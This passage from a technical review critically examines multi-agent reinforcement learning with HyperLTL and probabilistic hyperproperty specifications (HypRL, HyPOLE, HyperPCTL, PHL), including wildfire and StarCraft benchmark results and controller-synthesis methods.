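The formula for the wildfire task combines extinguishing fires, rescuing victims, staying in range and keeping the medic out of the fire. Hsu and colleagues measure how many steps the agents need to extinguish all the fires and to rescue all the victims, as well as the average distance between the agents. An attempt times out after 1,000 steps on the three-by-three grid and 10,000 on the five-by-five grid.

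The table combines the main results with those from the appendix. Reward 1 gives 50 points for a fire and 10 for a victim, and reward 2 swaps these values.

| Grid | Reward | Average distance | Steps to extinguish all fires | Steps to rescue all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | Reward 1 (appendix only) | above 2.5 | 77.13 ± 5.7 | timed out |
| 3×3 | Reward 2 | 2.5 | 33.43 ± 4.1 | 787.03 ± 31.8 |
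| 3×3 | HypRL | 2.30 | 18.94 ± 1.1 | 143.55 ± 1.1 |
| 5×5 | Reward 1 (appendix only) | 4.2 or above | 31.2 ± 4.5 | 7,057.8 ± 1,047.9 |
| 5×5 | Reward 2 | 4.2 | 62.7 ± 9.7 | timed out |
| 5×5 | HypRL | 2.1 | 59.5 ± 14.3 | 8,057.5 ± 121.4 |

The distances for reward 1 are inferred from Hsu and colleagues' statement that reward 2 was better on every measure on the small grid, and that reward 1 was better only in number of steps on the larger grid.

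In the main text, Hsu and colleagues compare HypRL only with PPO using reward 2, and conclude that PPO without HypRL fails to rescue the victims within 10,000 steps. With reward 1, however, PPO succeeded on the larger, five-by-five grid and was faster than HypRL at both tasks. The difference in rescue times is smaller than its standard error, so the two may be equally good at rescuing. HypRL's clear advantage on that grid is that its agents stayed closer together. Hsu and colleagues say they chose reward 2 because it was consistently better on the small grid. That is a reasonable way to choose one reward for both grids, but it leaves the stronger competitor on the larger grid out of the main text.

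However, the agents did not always stay close enough, assuming that the reported distance is the one used in the formula. The formula requires a distance below 3. Distances on the grid are whole numbers, so agents that obey the formula are never more than 2 apart, but HypRL's agents averaged 2.30 and 2.1. Two cells on the three-by-three grid are at most 4 apart, so an average of 2.30 means the agents were out of range at least 15% of the time. A single step out of range violates the formula, so at least some runs failed, and probably most did. The poster's summary that HypRL obeys the relational constraints is therefore wrong for this task.

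The medic is also very slow. HypRL's medic needed 144 steps on the three-by-three task, while the plans described earlier finish the whole task in six or seven. A medic that chose among its five actions at random, and stayed where it was when it moved into a wall, would visit both victims' cells after about 39 steps on average. Even if the rescue in $f$ counted only after a randomly moving firefighter had been there, the average would be at most 62. On the five-by-five grid, a random walk from one corner to the opposite one takes about 134 steps on average, while HypRL's rescues took more than 8,000. HypRL's firefighter did better, needing 19 steps on the small grid, where a random one would need at least 45.

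Two weaknesses described earlier may explain why the medic is slow. The reward often does not change when the medic makes progress, and the agents' coordinates do not show which victims are safe.

The poster adds two larger grids. On the eight-by-eight grid, HypRL took 4,150 steps to extinguish the fires and 386 to rescue the victims. The hand-made reward took 16,802 steps for the fires and ran out of steps before rescuing the victims. On the ten-by-ten grid, HypRL took 21,273 and 570 steps, while the hand-made reward ran out of steps on the fires and took 29,024 steps for the rescues. The medic was, oddly, much faster on these grids than on the five-by-five one, and the poster does not explain why. HypRL's average distances were 6.94 and 5.3, so the agents were usually out of range unless Hsu and colleagues raised the limit for the larger grids, which the poster does not mention.

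### Sharing one resource

In the last experiment, which appears only in the appendix, two agents share one resource on a four-by-four grid. An agent's energy rises by one each time it gets the resource. The formula has no quantifier alternation:

$$\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{Resource}_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{Resource}_{\tau_2}\wedge\mathbf{G}\big(|\text{Energy}_{\tau_1}-\text{Energy}_{\tau_2}|<\delta\big).$$

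Here $\delta=10$. Each episode has 100 steps, and Hsu and colleagues give 50 units per agent as the best possible result.

With HypRL, both agents used little of the resource at first, and one got noticeably more than the other between episodes 150 and 270. The gap almost disappeared after episode 400, and by the end of training each agent got about 40 to 45 units per episode. One hand-made reward, which gave 2 points for using the resource and −1 for too large a gap, raised the average to the optimum but left the agents unequal. The other three hand-made rewards reduced the inequality but did worse than HypRL overall. One of these, which gave 10 and −5, is again the first reward multiplied by five.

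HypRL gave up some of the resource for a more equal division, as the designers wanted, but the agents were not satisfying the formula as written. On a finite trace, "infinitely often" ($\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}$) concerns only the last step, so the formula requires *both* agents to have the resource at step 100. If only one can use it at a time, as the optimum of 50 units each suggests, no episode can satisfy the formula, and every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero. The agents still learned to share because HypRL's return adds up the scores of all the unfinished runs. A formula closer to the intended meaning would, for example, require each agent to use the resource at least once in every ten steps.

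### Satisfaction probability and replication

HypRL is meant to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but none of the experiments measures that probability. In an early version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues still say that HypRL beats standard methods at maximising it. The poster gives a satisfaction probability, but for two example runs per agent, not for a trained policy.

Measuring it would take only the several hundred test episodes calculated earlier. Counting the episodes that satisfy the whole formula would also show whether the same episodes are both fast and safe. On Pentagon, for example, the average numbers of steps and collisions do not show how many episodes reached both goals without a collision.

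Hsu and colleagues published HypRL in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The experiments appear to have no public code, independent replication or published critique. Anyone repeating them would also have to reconstruct the handwritten robustness functions. HyPOLE, by Rafieioskouei and colleagues, includes a version of the wildfire task with partial views, but it is not an independent test because all three people who wrote HypRL also co-wrote it.

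## How can it be done when each agent sees only part of the environment?

A "there is" agent has to respond to another agent's trace, but in many tasks it cannot observe that trace. In the wildfire task, for example, smoke may hide everything outside an agent's own cell. HypRL builds the medic's policy from the firefighter's run so far, which a medic in the smoke cannot see. HyPOLE trains a network to predict that run from what the medic can see. Like HypRL, HyPOLE replaces "there is" with Skolem functions and uses robustness values as rewards.

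### Acting on a history

In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation after each action instead of seeing the state. The probability of each observation depends on the state and the action. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its policy bases each action on the whole history, because the latest observation may leave out something the agent saw earlier.

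When several agents share one reward and each acts on its own history, the model is a *decentralised* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Rafieioskouei and colleagues turn a single POMDP into a Dec-POMDP with one agent for each trace variable. The states stay the same, an action becomes a tuple with one entry per agent, and each agent gets its own observation.

Finding the best policies is much harder in this setting. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts the possible policies. An agent with two possible observations has $1+2+4+8+16=31$ possible observation histories in a five-step task. With four actions, it has $4^{31}$ deterministic policies, or about $4.6\times10^{18}$, and two such agents have about $2\times10^{37}$ pairs of policies. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, solving an MDP exactly takes polynomial time, while solving a Dec-POMDP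 is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time. There are far fewer policies that use only the latest observation, but Amato notes that they can be arbitrarily worse.

### From histories back to traces

A HyperLTL formula is about traces, and a history is not a trace. To connect the two, Rafieioskouei and colleagues introduce a function $\Phi(h,\zeta)$, which scores how well a path $\zeta$ explains a history $h$. The path with the highest score stands for what really happened, and its labels form the trace. They call $\Phi$ *path-consistent* if the path that produced a history always gets the highest score:

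$$\zeta\in\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\zeta'}\Phi(h,\zeta')\quad\text{whenever }\zeta\text{ produced }h.$$

This condition allows paths to tie for the top score. Suppose a victim is in either $f$ or $g$, and the firefighter has so far moved only from $a$ to $b$. The history is the same in both cases, so both paths must get the top score, and choosing one of them may give the wrong trace. HyPOLE nevertheless states in its proof of Theorem 5.1 that the top-scoring path is the real one. That holds only if no two paths can produce the same history, but then an agent could work out the full state from its own history, and the environment would not be hidden.

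Training does not need $\Phi$. Rafieioskouei and colleagues use the assumption only to calculate rewards during training, when a simulator already has the true path. Scoring that path directly and defining success by the true traces also removes the problem from the theorem.

The reward for step $k$ is the robustness of the agents' zipped trace up to step $k+1$. It therefore includes the state that the action leads to, whereas HypRL's reward for the same step stops at the state where the agents choose the action.

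### Training together, acting alone

HyPOLE uses *centralised training for decentralised execution* (CTDE). During training, the algorithm can use anything the simulator provides, including the full state and the other agents' observations. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history. Amato describes two alternatives. One is to centralise both stages, but then the agents must communicate during the task, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other is to let each agent learn alone.

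The CTDE algorithms in HyPOLE learn a joint value $Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)$, the expected return if agents with the joint history $\mathbf h$ take the joint action $\mathbf a$. They also learn a value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each agent, which depends only on that agent's history and action. Each agent later picks the action with the highest individual value. This works if the separate choices add up to the best joint action:

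$$\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\mathbf a}Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\Big(\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition *Individual-Global-Max*, or IGM. HyPOLE runs with three algorithms that secure it in different ways:

- VDN (value-decomposition networks) makes the joint value the sum of the individual values.
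- QMIX, which *QMIX* (2018) introduced, combines the individual values with a *mixing network*. The network can be complicated, but raising one agent's value must never lower the joint value.
- QTRAN learns the joint value without such a restriction. It then fits individual values whose sum, after a correction that does not depend on the actions, equals the joint value at the best joint action and is at least as high everywhere else.

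The restrictions in VDN and QMIX matter especially for relational requirements. Suppose the firefighter and the medic reach a fork at the same time and must stay in range of each other. Going left together is worth 1, going right together is worth 0.8, and separating is worth −1. If the medic's individual value for left is at least as high as for right, QMIX must rate "firefighter right, medic left" at least as highly as "both right", even though their true values are −1 and 0.8. If the medic's value for right is higher, the same problem appears when the firefighter goes left. QMIX cannot represent a task in which an agent's better action depends on what another agent does at the same moment, and neither can VDN, which is a special case of QMIX.

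QTRAN can find the best joint action in this example. If each agent's value is 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, the values sum to 1 when both go left, 0.8 when both go right and 0.9 when they separate. No sum is below the true value, and the sum for the best joint action is exact. Both agents go left because left has the higher value for each of them.

QMIX may still learn to prefer left for both agents despite a wrong estimate, but a wrong estimate can also lead to a wrong choice. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) gives a game in which two agents receive 12 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX may learn to avoid the first action, in which case the agents receive 0.

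More general algorithms are not necessarily better in practice. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX's restriction helps it learn from fewer samples in StarCraft battles. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) found that QTRAN performed poorly on one of the easier battle maps.

### Predicting the unseen agent

An agent with a "for all" variable chooses its actions as in any other CTDE method. For an agent with a "there is" variable, HyPOLE adds an *encoder-decoder*, a network that compresses what the agent observes and uses the compressed version to predict the states of the "for all" agents that come before that agent in the formula.

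During training the simulator provides the true states, so the network can learn by comparing its predictions with them. Rafieioskouei and colleagues keep the 10,000 most recent pairs of an observation and the state at the same step. They train the network on random batches of 32 pairs to minimise the squared error. As the error falls, they update the network less often, from once every 50 steps to once every 1,000.

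The prediction then goes into a recurrent network, which has memory and whose output determines the agent's action values. In the paper's notation, this network stands in for the Skolem function, and the CTDE algorithm trains it together with everything else. The medic's policy therefore depends on its own observations and a guess about the firefighter. Unlike a Skolem function in the logical sense, the policy never produces a complete witness trace.

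The network calculates its guess from the medic's observations, so the guess adds no information to them. A "for all" medic with a good enough recurrent network could learn the same behaviour. The encoder-decoder adds separate training on what the observations reveal about the other agent, which the medic would otherwise have to learn from rewards alone. The set of possible policies is no larger with "for all, there is", although Rafieioskouei and colleagues attribute its benefit to a larger space of policies to search.

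Minimizing squared error also produces misleading guesses when the other agent is unpredictable. If the firefighter is equally likely to be at coordinate −1 or 1, and the medic cannot tell which, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 0, where the firefighter never is.

### The two theorems

By Theorem 5.1, if $\Phi$ is path-consistent, then policies that are optimal for the Skolemised formula also maximise the probability of satisfying the original one. By Theorem 5.3, if a CTDE algorithm learns an optimal joint value function that has the IGM property, then the resulting individual policies maximise the probability of satisfying the Skolemised formula. The end of the proof adds the condition that the encoder-decoder reconstructs the other agents' traces accurately while the agents act on their own.

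The mismatch between reward and formula that undermines HypRL's proof also undermines these two. Even if the reward matched the formula exactly, the theorems would cover few tasks in which partial observation matters.

In a variant of the fork example, only one branch is open. The firefighter can see which one, the medic cannot, and both must move at the same time. The best joint action depends on what the firefighter has seen. But the medic's history is the same in both cases, so the medic's individual values are too, and the action they favour is wrong in one of the cases. IGM therefore fails. An accurate prediction of what the firefighter sees would restore it, but the medic can't make one from its own observations.

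The conditions are easier to meet in a deterministic task that always starts the same way, because a medic that has learned the firefighter's routine only needs to count steps to know what the firefighter is doing. The observations in HyPOLE's wildfire experiments include the step number. Agents can't rely on counting steps in the StarCraft battles, which are noisy and begin with random moves.

### Tactics for StarCraft battles

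Most of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. One agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Agents see only what is within 9 units of distance and can shoot at enemies within 6. The team wins by destroying every enemy unit before time runs out. Samvelyan and colleagues provide a standard shaped reward, with points for damage and kills and a bonus for victory, and a sparse reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Rafieioskouei and colleagues found the sparse reward much worse in early tests and used the shaped reward as the baseline.

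The formulas describe tactics as well as victory. In *focused fire*, the allies gather within range of the same enemy, damage and kill it, and repeat this until they win. Another formula requires the Medivac, a medical unit, to move towards allies in poor health. A third requires the agents to attack only when their weapons are ready, which the paper calls *kiting*. The formula for the corridor map requires them to hold a narrow pass and fight from there.

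Each SMAC result is the median of ten training runs with different random seeds, and each evaluation uses 32 test battles. Besides the CTDE algorithms, the tests include independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns alone. The table lists gains in percentage points, and every formula in it has only "for all" quantifiers.

| Map | Tactic | Win rate with HyPOLE compared with the shaped reward |
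|---|---|---|
| 3m | focused fire | similar for all algorithms |
| 8m | focused fire | higher for all four, by up to about 60 points for IQL |
| 2s3z | focused fire | clearly higher for QTRAN and IQL, unstable for VDN |
| 3s5z | focused fire | higher in the end, but QMIX is behind for the first 700,000 steps |
| bane_vs_bane | focused fire | higher for QMIX, by up to 90 points, and for VDN |
| 5m_vs_6m | kiting | no gain for QMIX or QTRAN |
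| MMM | Medivac support | higher for all four, by up to 50 points for QTRAN |
| MMM2 | Medivac support | clearly higher for QMIX; about 5% against 0% for IQL; 0% either way for QTRAN |
| corridor | holding the pass | about 60% against under 5% for QMIX |

The most striking case is Corridor, where six allied Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but can surround them. After five million training steps, the agents trained with HyPOLE formed a line across the pass. The agents trained with the shaped reward split into three groups, which the enemy could overwhelm one at a time.

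On 5m_vs_6m, where five marines face six, HyPOLE did only about as well as the shaped reward. The kiting formula still gave higher win rates than the focused-fire formula with every algorithm.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues also wrote a defensive formula for 3m, requiring the agents to stay out of the enemies' range. The agents learned to retreat and lost no units. This shows that a formula can produce a very different style of play, but not that agents win by playing this way, because SMAC counts a battle as lost if time runs out.

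### Noisy battles and larger fires

MessySMAC makes the battles harder by adding noise to the observations and random moves at the start. Rafieioskouei and colleagues used 10 or 12 random steps and five training runs per method, half as many as for SMAC. On the 8m map, HyPOLE reached win rates of up to 25% with QMIX and QTRAN, while the same algorithms with the shaped reward never won. On MMM, HyPOLE raised VDN's win rate from under 10% to about 35%. The largest gain was about 80 percentage points, for IQL on 3m.

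Some combinations benefited little or not at all. IQL won no games on 8m with either reward. On MMM, QMIX with the "for all" formula did only slightly better than plain QMIX, and QTRAN with that formula did worse than plain QTRAN.

The wildfire experiments use four maps, from a five-by-five grid with one fire and one victim to a ten-by-ten grid with three fires and two victims. Each agent sees only what is within a fixed range. The experiments again use ten training runs, with three hand-made rewards as baselines. All three give 20 points for each fire and each victim and deduct 10 if the agents are out of range or the medic enters a fire. Some also add 100 points for completing the mission.

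On the smallest task and the two larger grids, agents trained with HyPOLE put out the fires and rescued the victims in fewer steps than those trained with any of the hand-made rewards. But on the five-by-five grid with three fires, QTRAN performed better with two of the hand-made rewards than with HyPOLE.

As in the HypRL experiments, the formula includes guidance that the baselines lack. It requires the agents to get closer to some fire or victim at each step until they put out the fire or rescue the victim, while the hand-made rewards give nothing for getting closer. The results also cover only speed, not how often the agents stayed in range or kept the medic out of the fire, although the formula requires both.

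### What the "there is" quantifier adds

For several tasks, Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained agents with two versions of the same formula, one with "for all" before every variable and one that changes the last "for all" to "there is". In the MMM battles, the last variable belongs to the Medivac, which has to respond to what the fighting units do.

| Task | Where "for all, there is" did better |
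|---|---|
| MMM | QMIX and VDN |
| MMM, noisy version | QMIX and QTRAN |
| MMM2 | QMIX, slightly |
| Wildfire, 8×8 grid | VDN, which converged after 500,000 steps instead of 800,000 |
| Wildfire, 10×10 grid | QTRAN |

In the wildfire formula as printed, the variable that can be existentially quantified belongs to the firefighter. The firefighter therefore predicts what the medic is doing, whereas in the paper's worked example the medic predicts what the firefighter is doing.

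Both versions reward a run identically and differ only in the encoder-decoder, so the comparison does not test the logical difference between the quantifiers. The results are evidence that predicting other agents can help. One could add the same network to plain QMIX with the shaped reward, but Rafieioskouei and colleagues do not report that test.

The encoder-decoder also takes time. They measured training on MMM for one million steps:

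| Method | Average time, presumably in seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 10,385 | |
| HyPOLE, "for all" only | 11,100 | 7% |
| HyPOLE, "for all, there is" | 16,871 | 62% |

They describe the smaller increase as about 6%. The larger increase may be slightly too high, because the "there is" average leaves out IQL, while the other two averages appear to include it. IQL has no mixing network, so it should be one of the faster algorithms.

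Counting only training steps makes the benefit look larger than it is. On the 8×8 wildfire grid with "there is", VDN needed 500,000 steps with the encoder-decoder and 800,000 without it, a saving of 38%. If each step there takes as much extra time as on MMM, those 500,000 steps take as long as 760,000 without the encoder-decoder, which saves only about 5% of the training time. The number of steps may still matter more where experience is hard to collect, as with real robots.

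### What caused the gains in battle?

On seven of the nine SMAC maps, including corridor and bane_vs_bane, Rafieioskouei and colleagues used only "for all" formulas, so neither quantifier alternation nor the encoder-decoder can explain the gains on those maps. Like the wildfire rules, these formulas concern one joint run, so plain LTL would be enough to express them.

Two differences from the baseline remain: the formulas contain tactics that the shaped reward leaves out, and robustness values combine the parts of a requirement with minima and maxima, whereas the shaped reward adds up points. No experiment in the paper separates the effects of these differences. A useful control would add points for the tactic, such as standing in the pass, to the standard shaped reward. If that agent also won about 60% of its battles on corridor, the tactic would be the explanation.

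There is good reason to suspect the tactic, because Samvelyan and colleagues designed corridor so that the agents should wall off the pass. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, also describes blocking the pass as what the map requires. HyPOLE's formula gives its agents this solution, while the agents with the shaped reward have to discover it. It is useful to be able to give agents a known tactic in a precise language, but that is different from learning better with the same information.

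Knowing the tactic is not always enough, because the agents still have to learn when and how to apply it. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple script that had the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it died, then attack the next. The script performed relatively poorly across the benchmark, even though it was not bound by the limits on what each unit can see.

Hu and colleagues made the QMIX baseline stronger by tuning it, without any logical specification. The table compares their best median win rates with those Samvelyan and colleagues reported for the original benchmark.

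| Map | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | Plain QMIX, Hu and colleagues | Tuned QMIX, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| bane_vs_bane | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 69% | 98% | 100% |

On corridor, most of the difference came from Hu and colleagues replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights) with Adam while collecting experience from eight games in parallel. Tuned QMIX then beat HyPOLE's 60% by a wide margin. The two results may come from different amounts of training, and nobody seems to have tried HyPOLE's reward with the tuned settings. But the shaped reward is clearly enough to learn corridor, so the settings were at least partly why it failed in the HyPOLE experiments.

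The gain on bane_vs_bane raises another doubt. HyPOLE's lead of 90 percentage points means that plain QMIX was winning at most 10% of its battles at that point in training, yet in both of the other studies it eventually won at least 85%. HyPOLE may have learned much faster, or its baseline may have been unusually weak. Results on this map are known to vary widely between runs. Samvelyan and colleagues found that IQL, the simplest algorithm, easily learned to win on it while the others struggled.

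### A formula that demands victory and does not produce it

Rafieioskouei and colleagues also removed the clause about damaging enemies from the focused-fire formula. The win rate then fell to almost zero on 3m, the easiest map, where every other method did well. They conclude that HyPOLE depends strongly on the quality and completeness of its specifications.

The shortened formula was not wrong about the goal, however. It has the form

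$$\big[(\text{all allies are in range of one enemy})\;\mathbf{U}\;(\text{another enemy has died})\big]\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{win}.$$

Because of the outer "until", a team can satisfy this formula only by winning, so a policy that maximised the probability of satisfying it would win as often as the tactic allows. The training failed to find such a policy, probably because the remaining clauses rarely give an untrained team a signal of progress. The number of dead enemies changes only when one dies, while the damage clause responds to every hit.

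A designer therefore has to write a formula that is both correct and informative during training. Making it informative amounts to shaping a reward, and it requires the same knowledge of what progress looks like. HyPOLE also has thresholds for the designer to tune. Rafieioskouei and colleagues note that setting them differently for different parts of a formula can give some parts priority, as point values do in a shaped reward.

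HyPOLE's main limitation, according to its paper, is that precise specifications are hard to write. HyPOLE also handles only discrete actions, such as moving up or down, because its CTDE algorithms compare the values of separate actions. Steering a car by a continuous angle would need a different kind of algorithm. The paper also advises against using HyPOLE when the agents' objectives are independent or have no temporal structure, since an ordinary reward is good enough in those cases.

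### Generating the formula automatically

Rafieioskouei and colleagues suggest that AI could write the specifications. Researchers are already working on this for other formal languages. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic checks to translate plain-English requirements into LTL. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tests 30 language models on writing complete specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and checks the specifications' syntax and meaning.

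ARTEMIS, a tool by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), produces several candidate formulas for a requirement, then shows the user example traces that satisfy some candidates but not others. Each time the user accepts or rejects a trace, the tool discards the candidates that classify it differently. If every trace splits the candidates evenly, four traces are enough to choose among sixteen. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier tools and reduced the work of checking by a factor of up to 10.83.

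Extending this to hyperproperties such as noninterference would require changing what the tool shows the user as well as its output language, because a user cannot judge hyperproperties one trace at a time. For a formula with only "for all" quantifiers, the tool could show small groups of traces. For a "for all, there is" formula, it would have to show a complete set of traces, because a trace that seems to have no partner might have one that the tool left out.

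A tool of this kind would also address only part of HyPOLE's problem. It could help a designer find a formula that expresses the intended goal, but the shortened focused-fire formula already required victory. To choose between that formula and the full one, the tool would have to train agents with both, or at least estimate how often an untrained team's reward would change.

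## What can be guaranteed when the environment's probabilities are known?

A designer who knows an MDP's transition probabilities can calculate how a policy will behave instead of estimating it from episodes. For some requirements, a program can then prove that a policy is safe, find a safe policy, or prove that none exists. The difficulty depends on which policies the program must consider and on what the requirement compares.

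### Comparing probabilities

Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour designed the logic of *HyperPCTL* for Markov chains, where the policy is already fixed. Its variables stand for starting states instead of traces. Suppose the printing machine has one starting state for each secret, and "one" labels the states in which it has printed 1. Probabilistic noninterference is then

$$\forall s.\forall s'.\;(\text{start}_s\wedge\text{start}_{s'})\to\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{one}_s)=\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{one}_{s'}).$$

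Here $\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{one}_s)$ is the probability that a run from $s$ eventually prints 1. The noisy copier fails because this probability is 0.1 for one secret and 0.9 for the other, while the fair coin passes because it is 0.5 for both.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate such leaks with a program that has two threads. One thread counts a secret number $h$ down to zero and then sets a public variable to 2. The other sets the variable to 1 in a single step. At each step, a fair coin decides which thread moves. The counting thread needs $2h+2$ steps, and the final value is 1 only if this thread finishes before the other one moves. This happens with probability $2^{-(2h+2)}$, which is 1/4 for $h=0$ and 1/4,096 for $h=5$. Both final values are possible for every secret, but an observer who can run the program many times with the same secret can estimate $h$ from how often each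 value appears.

A program checks the formula for a known chain by solving linear equations in which each state's probability of reaching the target is the weighted average of its successors' probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, runs from the two starting states reach the target with probabilities $0.4+0.2\times0.2$ and $0.3+0.7\times0.2$. Both equal 0.44, so the chain satisfies the equality.

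Other formulas refer to several runs at once, such as one about the probability that two runs look alike at every step. Checking these formulas requires self-composition. For a fixed formula, the checking time is still polynomial in the size of the chain, but it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Quantifying over policies

Before anyone has chosen a policy, a requirement may have to cover many of them. PHL, the logic of Dimitrova and colleagues, therefore has variables for policies, which verification researchers call *schedulers*. A scheduler's choices can be the agent's actions or the inputs that an outsider supplies. For example,

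$$\forall\sigma.\forall\sigma'.\;\big(\forall\pi{:}\sigma.\forall\pi'{:}\sigma'.\;\mathbf{G}(l_\pi\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\big)\to\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{end}_\sigma)=\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\text{end}_{\sigma'})$$

means that any two schedulers that supply the same public inputs make the program end with the same probability, whatever secret inputs they supply. The notation $\pi{:}\sigma$ means that $\pi$ ranges over the runs that $\sigma$ can produce.

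No algorithm can check every PHL formula, because a formula can require all of a policy's runs to contain the same sequence of actions, which prevents the policy from reacting to anything that happens. Dimitrova and colleagues use this to encode a problem already known to be undecidable. A *probabilistic Büchi automaton* reads an infinite sequence of letters and moves at random after each one. The problem is to decide whether some sequence makes the automaton visit certain states infinitely often with a probability above zero. In the encoding, the letters become actions, and choosing a sequence of letters becomes choosing a policy that cannot react.

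The proof relies on infinite runs and policies with unlimited memory. There are only finitely many deterministic policies with a given number of memory states, so a program can try them all. The number of deterministic policies is also finite when episodes have a fixed length, as in HypRL, but it is usually far too large to try them all.

For the general problem, Dimitrova and colleagues give one method that can prove certain "for all policies" formulas and another that can refute them. The proving method replaces the separate policies with a single policy that controls all copies of the MDP and has full information about them. If no such policy can violate the requirement, separate policies cannot either. If one can, the result is inconclusive, because that policy may use information that separate policies lack.

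The refuting method looks for a counterexample among policies with limited memory. It generates a candidate that meets the formula's condition on runs, then calculates the candidate's probabilities. If these meet the formula's limits, it excludes the candidate and tries another. Dimitrova and colleagues tested the method on their requirement that one robot's plan be robust against the others', allowing its chance of success to change by at most 0.25. The method found a counterexample on every grid. With two robots, generating the candidates took 12 seconds for an MDP of 16 states and 168 seconds for one of 625. With three robots and 36 states, it took 556 seconds, including 460 for the ninth and last candidate. Calculating the probabilities took about half a second per candidate.

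### Searching a family of controllers

Andriushchenko and colleagues search for policies that satisfy a probabilistic hyperproperty, considering only *controllers* that are deterministic and have no memory. Such a controller is a table with one action for each state. The search is finite but can be enormous. With 25 states and four actions, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, pairs of controllers.

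Suppose the requirement is that controller 1 must reach its target with at most the probability that controller 2 reaches its own. The method works as follows:

1. Create one variable for each controller and state, whose value is the action to take there. If the robot cannot tell two states apart, they share a variable. If an attacker can watch a certain state, both controllers share the variable for it. Every assignment of actions to variables then obeys these constraints automatically.
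2. Ignore the constraints for a moment and compute the lowest and highest probability that each controller could achieve. This is a standard MDP calculation.
3. Compare the two ranges. If they are 0.2 to 0.5 for controller 1 and 0.6 to 0.9 for controller 2, every pair in the family satisfies the requirement. If they are 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6, no pair does, and the method discards the whole family.
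4. If the ranges overlap, check whether the controllers at the ends of the ranges provide a solution. For example, if controller 1 can get down to 0.1 and controller 2 never falls below 0.3, the controller that achieves 0.1 works with any partner, provided it obeys the constraints.
5. If it does not obey them, split the family at a variable that causes the conflict, and repeat from step 2 for each part.

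Suppose the best controller goes left in one cell and right in another, but the robot cannot tell these cells apart. The method splits the family into controllers that go left in both cells, those that go right in both, and those that do something else in both. The ranges for each part are at least as narrow as those for the whole family, so the method can often accept or discard a part without examining its members.

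Andriushchenko and colleagues compared this search with HyperProb, a tool that translates the entire problem into one large logical formula for an SMT solver. HyperProb's times below include translation and solving, and each run had a one-hour limit.

| Problem | States | Controllers in the family | Family search | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password leak | 298 | 5 × 10²¹ | under 1 s | 133 s |
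| Timing attack | 244 | 5 × 10²¹ | under 1 s | 554 s |
| Timing attack, longer formula | 244 | 5 × 10²¹ | under 1 s | timed out |
| Thread scheduling | 45 | 2 × 10⁶ | under 1 s | about 4 s |
| Imitating a die with a coin | 20 | 3 × 10⁹ | timed out | about 7 s |
| Maze "splash-1" | 16 | 10⁷ | under 1 s | about 50 s |
| Maze "splash-2" | 25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,731 s | timed out |
| Maze "train" | 48 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 7 s | timed out |

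In the first four problems, the search found a counterexample before it had split the family, so these problems barely test how well splitting works. The mazes test this better. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since the maze with 48 states took 7 seconds and one with 25 took 29 minutes. On the die problem, splitting was ineffective, and the search had covered only 8% of the family after an hour.

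Further experiments add partial observability, which HyperProb does not support. A robot in a maze sees only which directions are open. Controllers for two secret starting places must earn almost the same reward and take the same action in certain sensitive places. In mazes with 434 and 1,260 states, no pair of memoryless controllers can meet these requirements and earn any reward, but some pairs with one bit of memory can. Adding that bit enlarges the families of controller pairs to about 10²¹ and 10²⁵, but the search took only 26 and 8 minutes to prove that no pair reaches a reward close to the maximum. With two bits, the search could not finish within an hour.

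### A class of requirements that is easier to solve

Searching only memoryless, deterministic policies leaves finitely many candidates, but it can also make the problem harder. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of requirements that a program can often check in polynomial time if policies may use memory and randomness.

They call these requirements *relational properties*. Each compares weighted sums of probabilities, and each probability is about a single run: that it reaches a set of states, stays in it, visits it infinitely often or eventually stays in it for good. For reaching a set of states, the basic form is

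$$\exists\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n.\;\sum_{i=1}^m q_i\cdot\Pr\nolimits_{s_i}^{\sigma_{k_i}}(\mathbf{F}\,T_i)\;\bowtie\;q,$$

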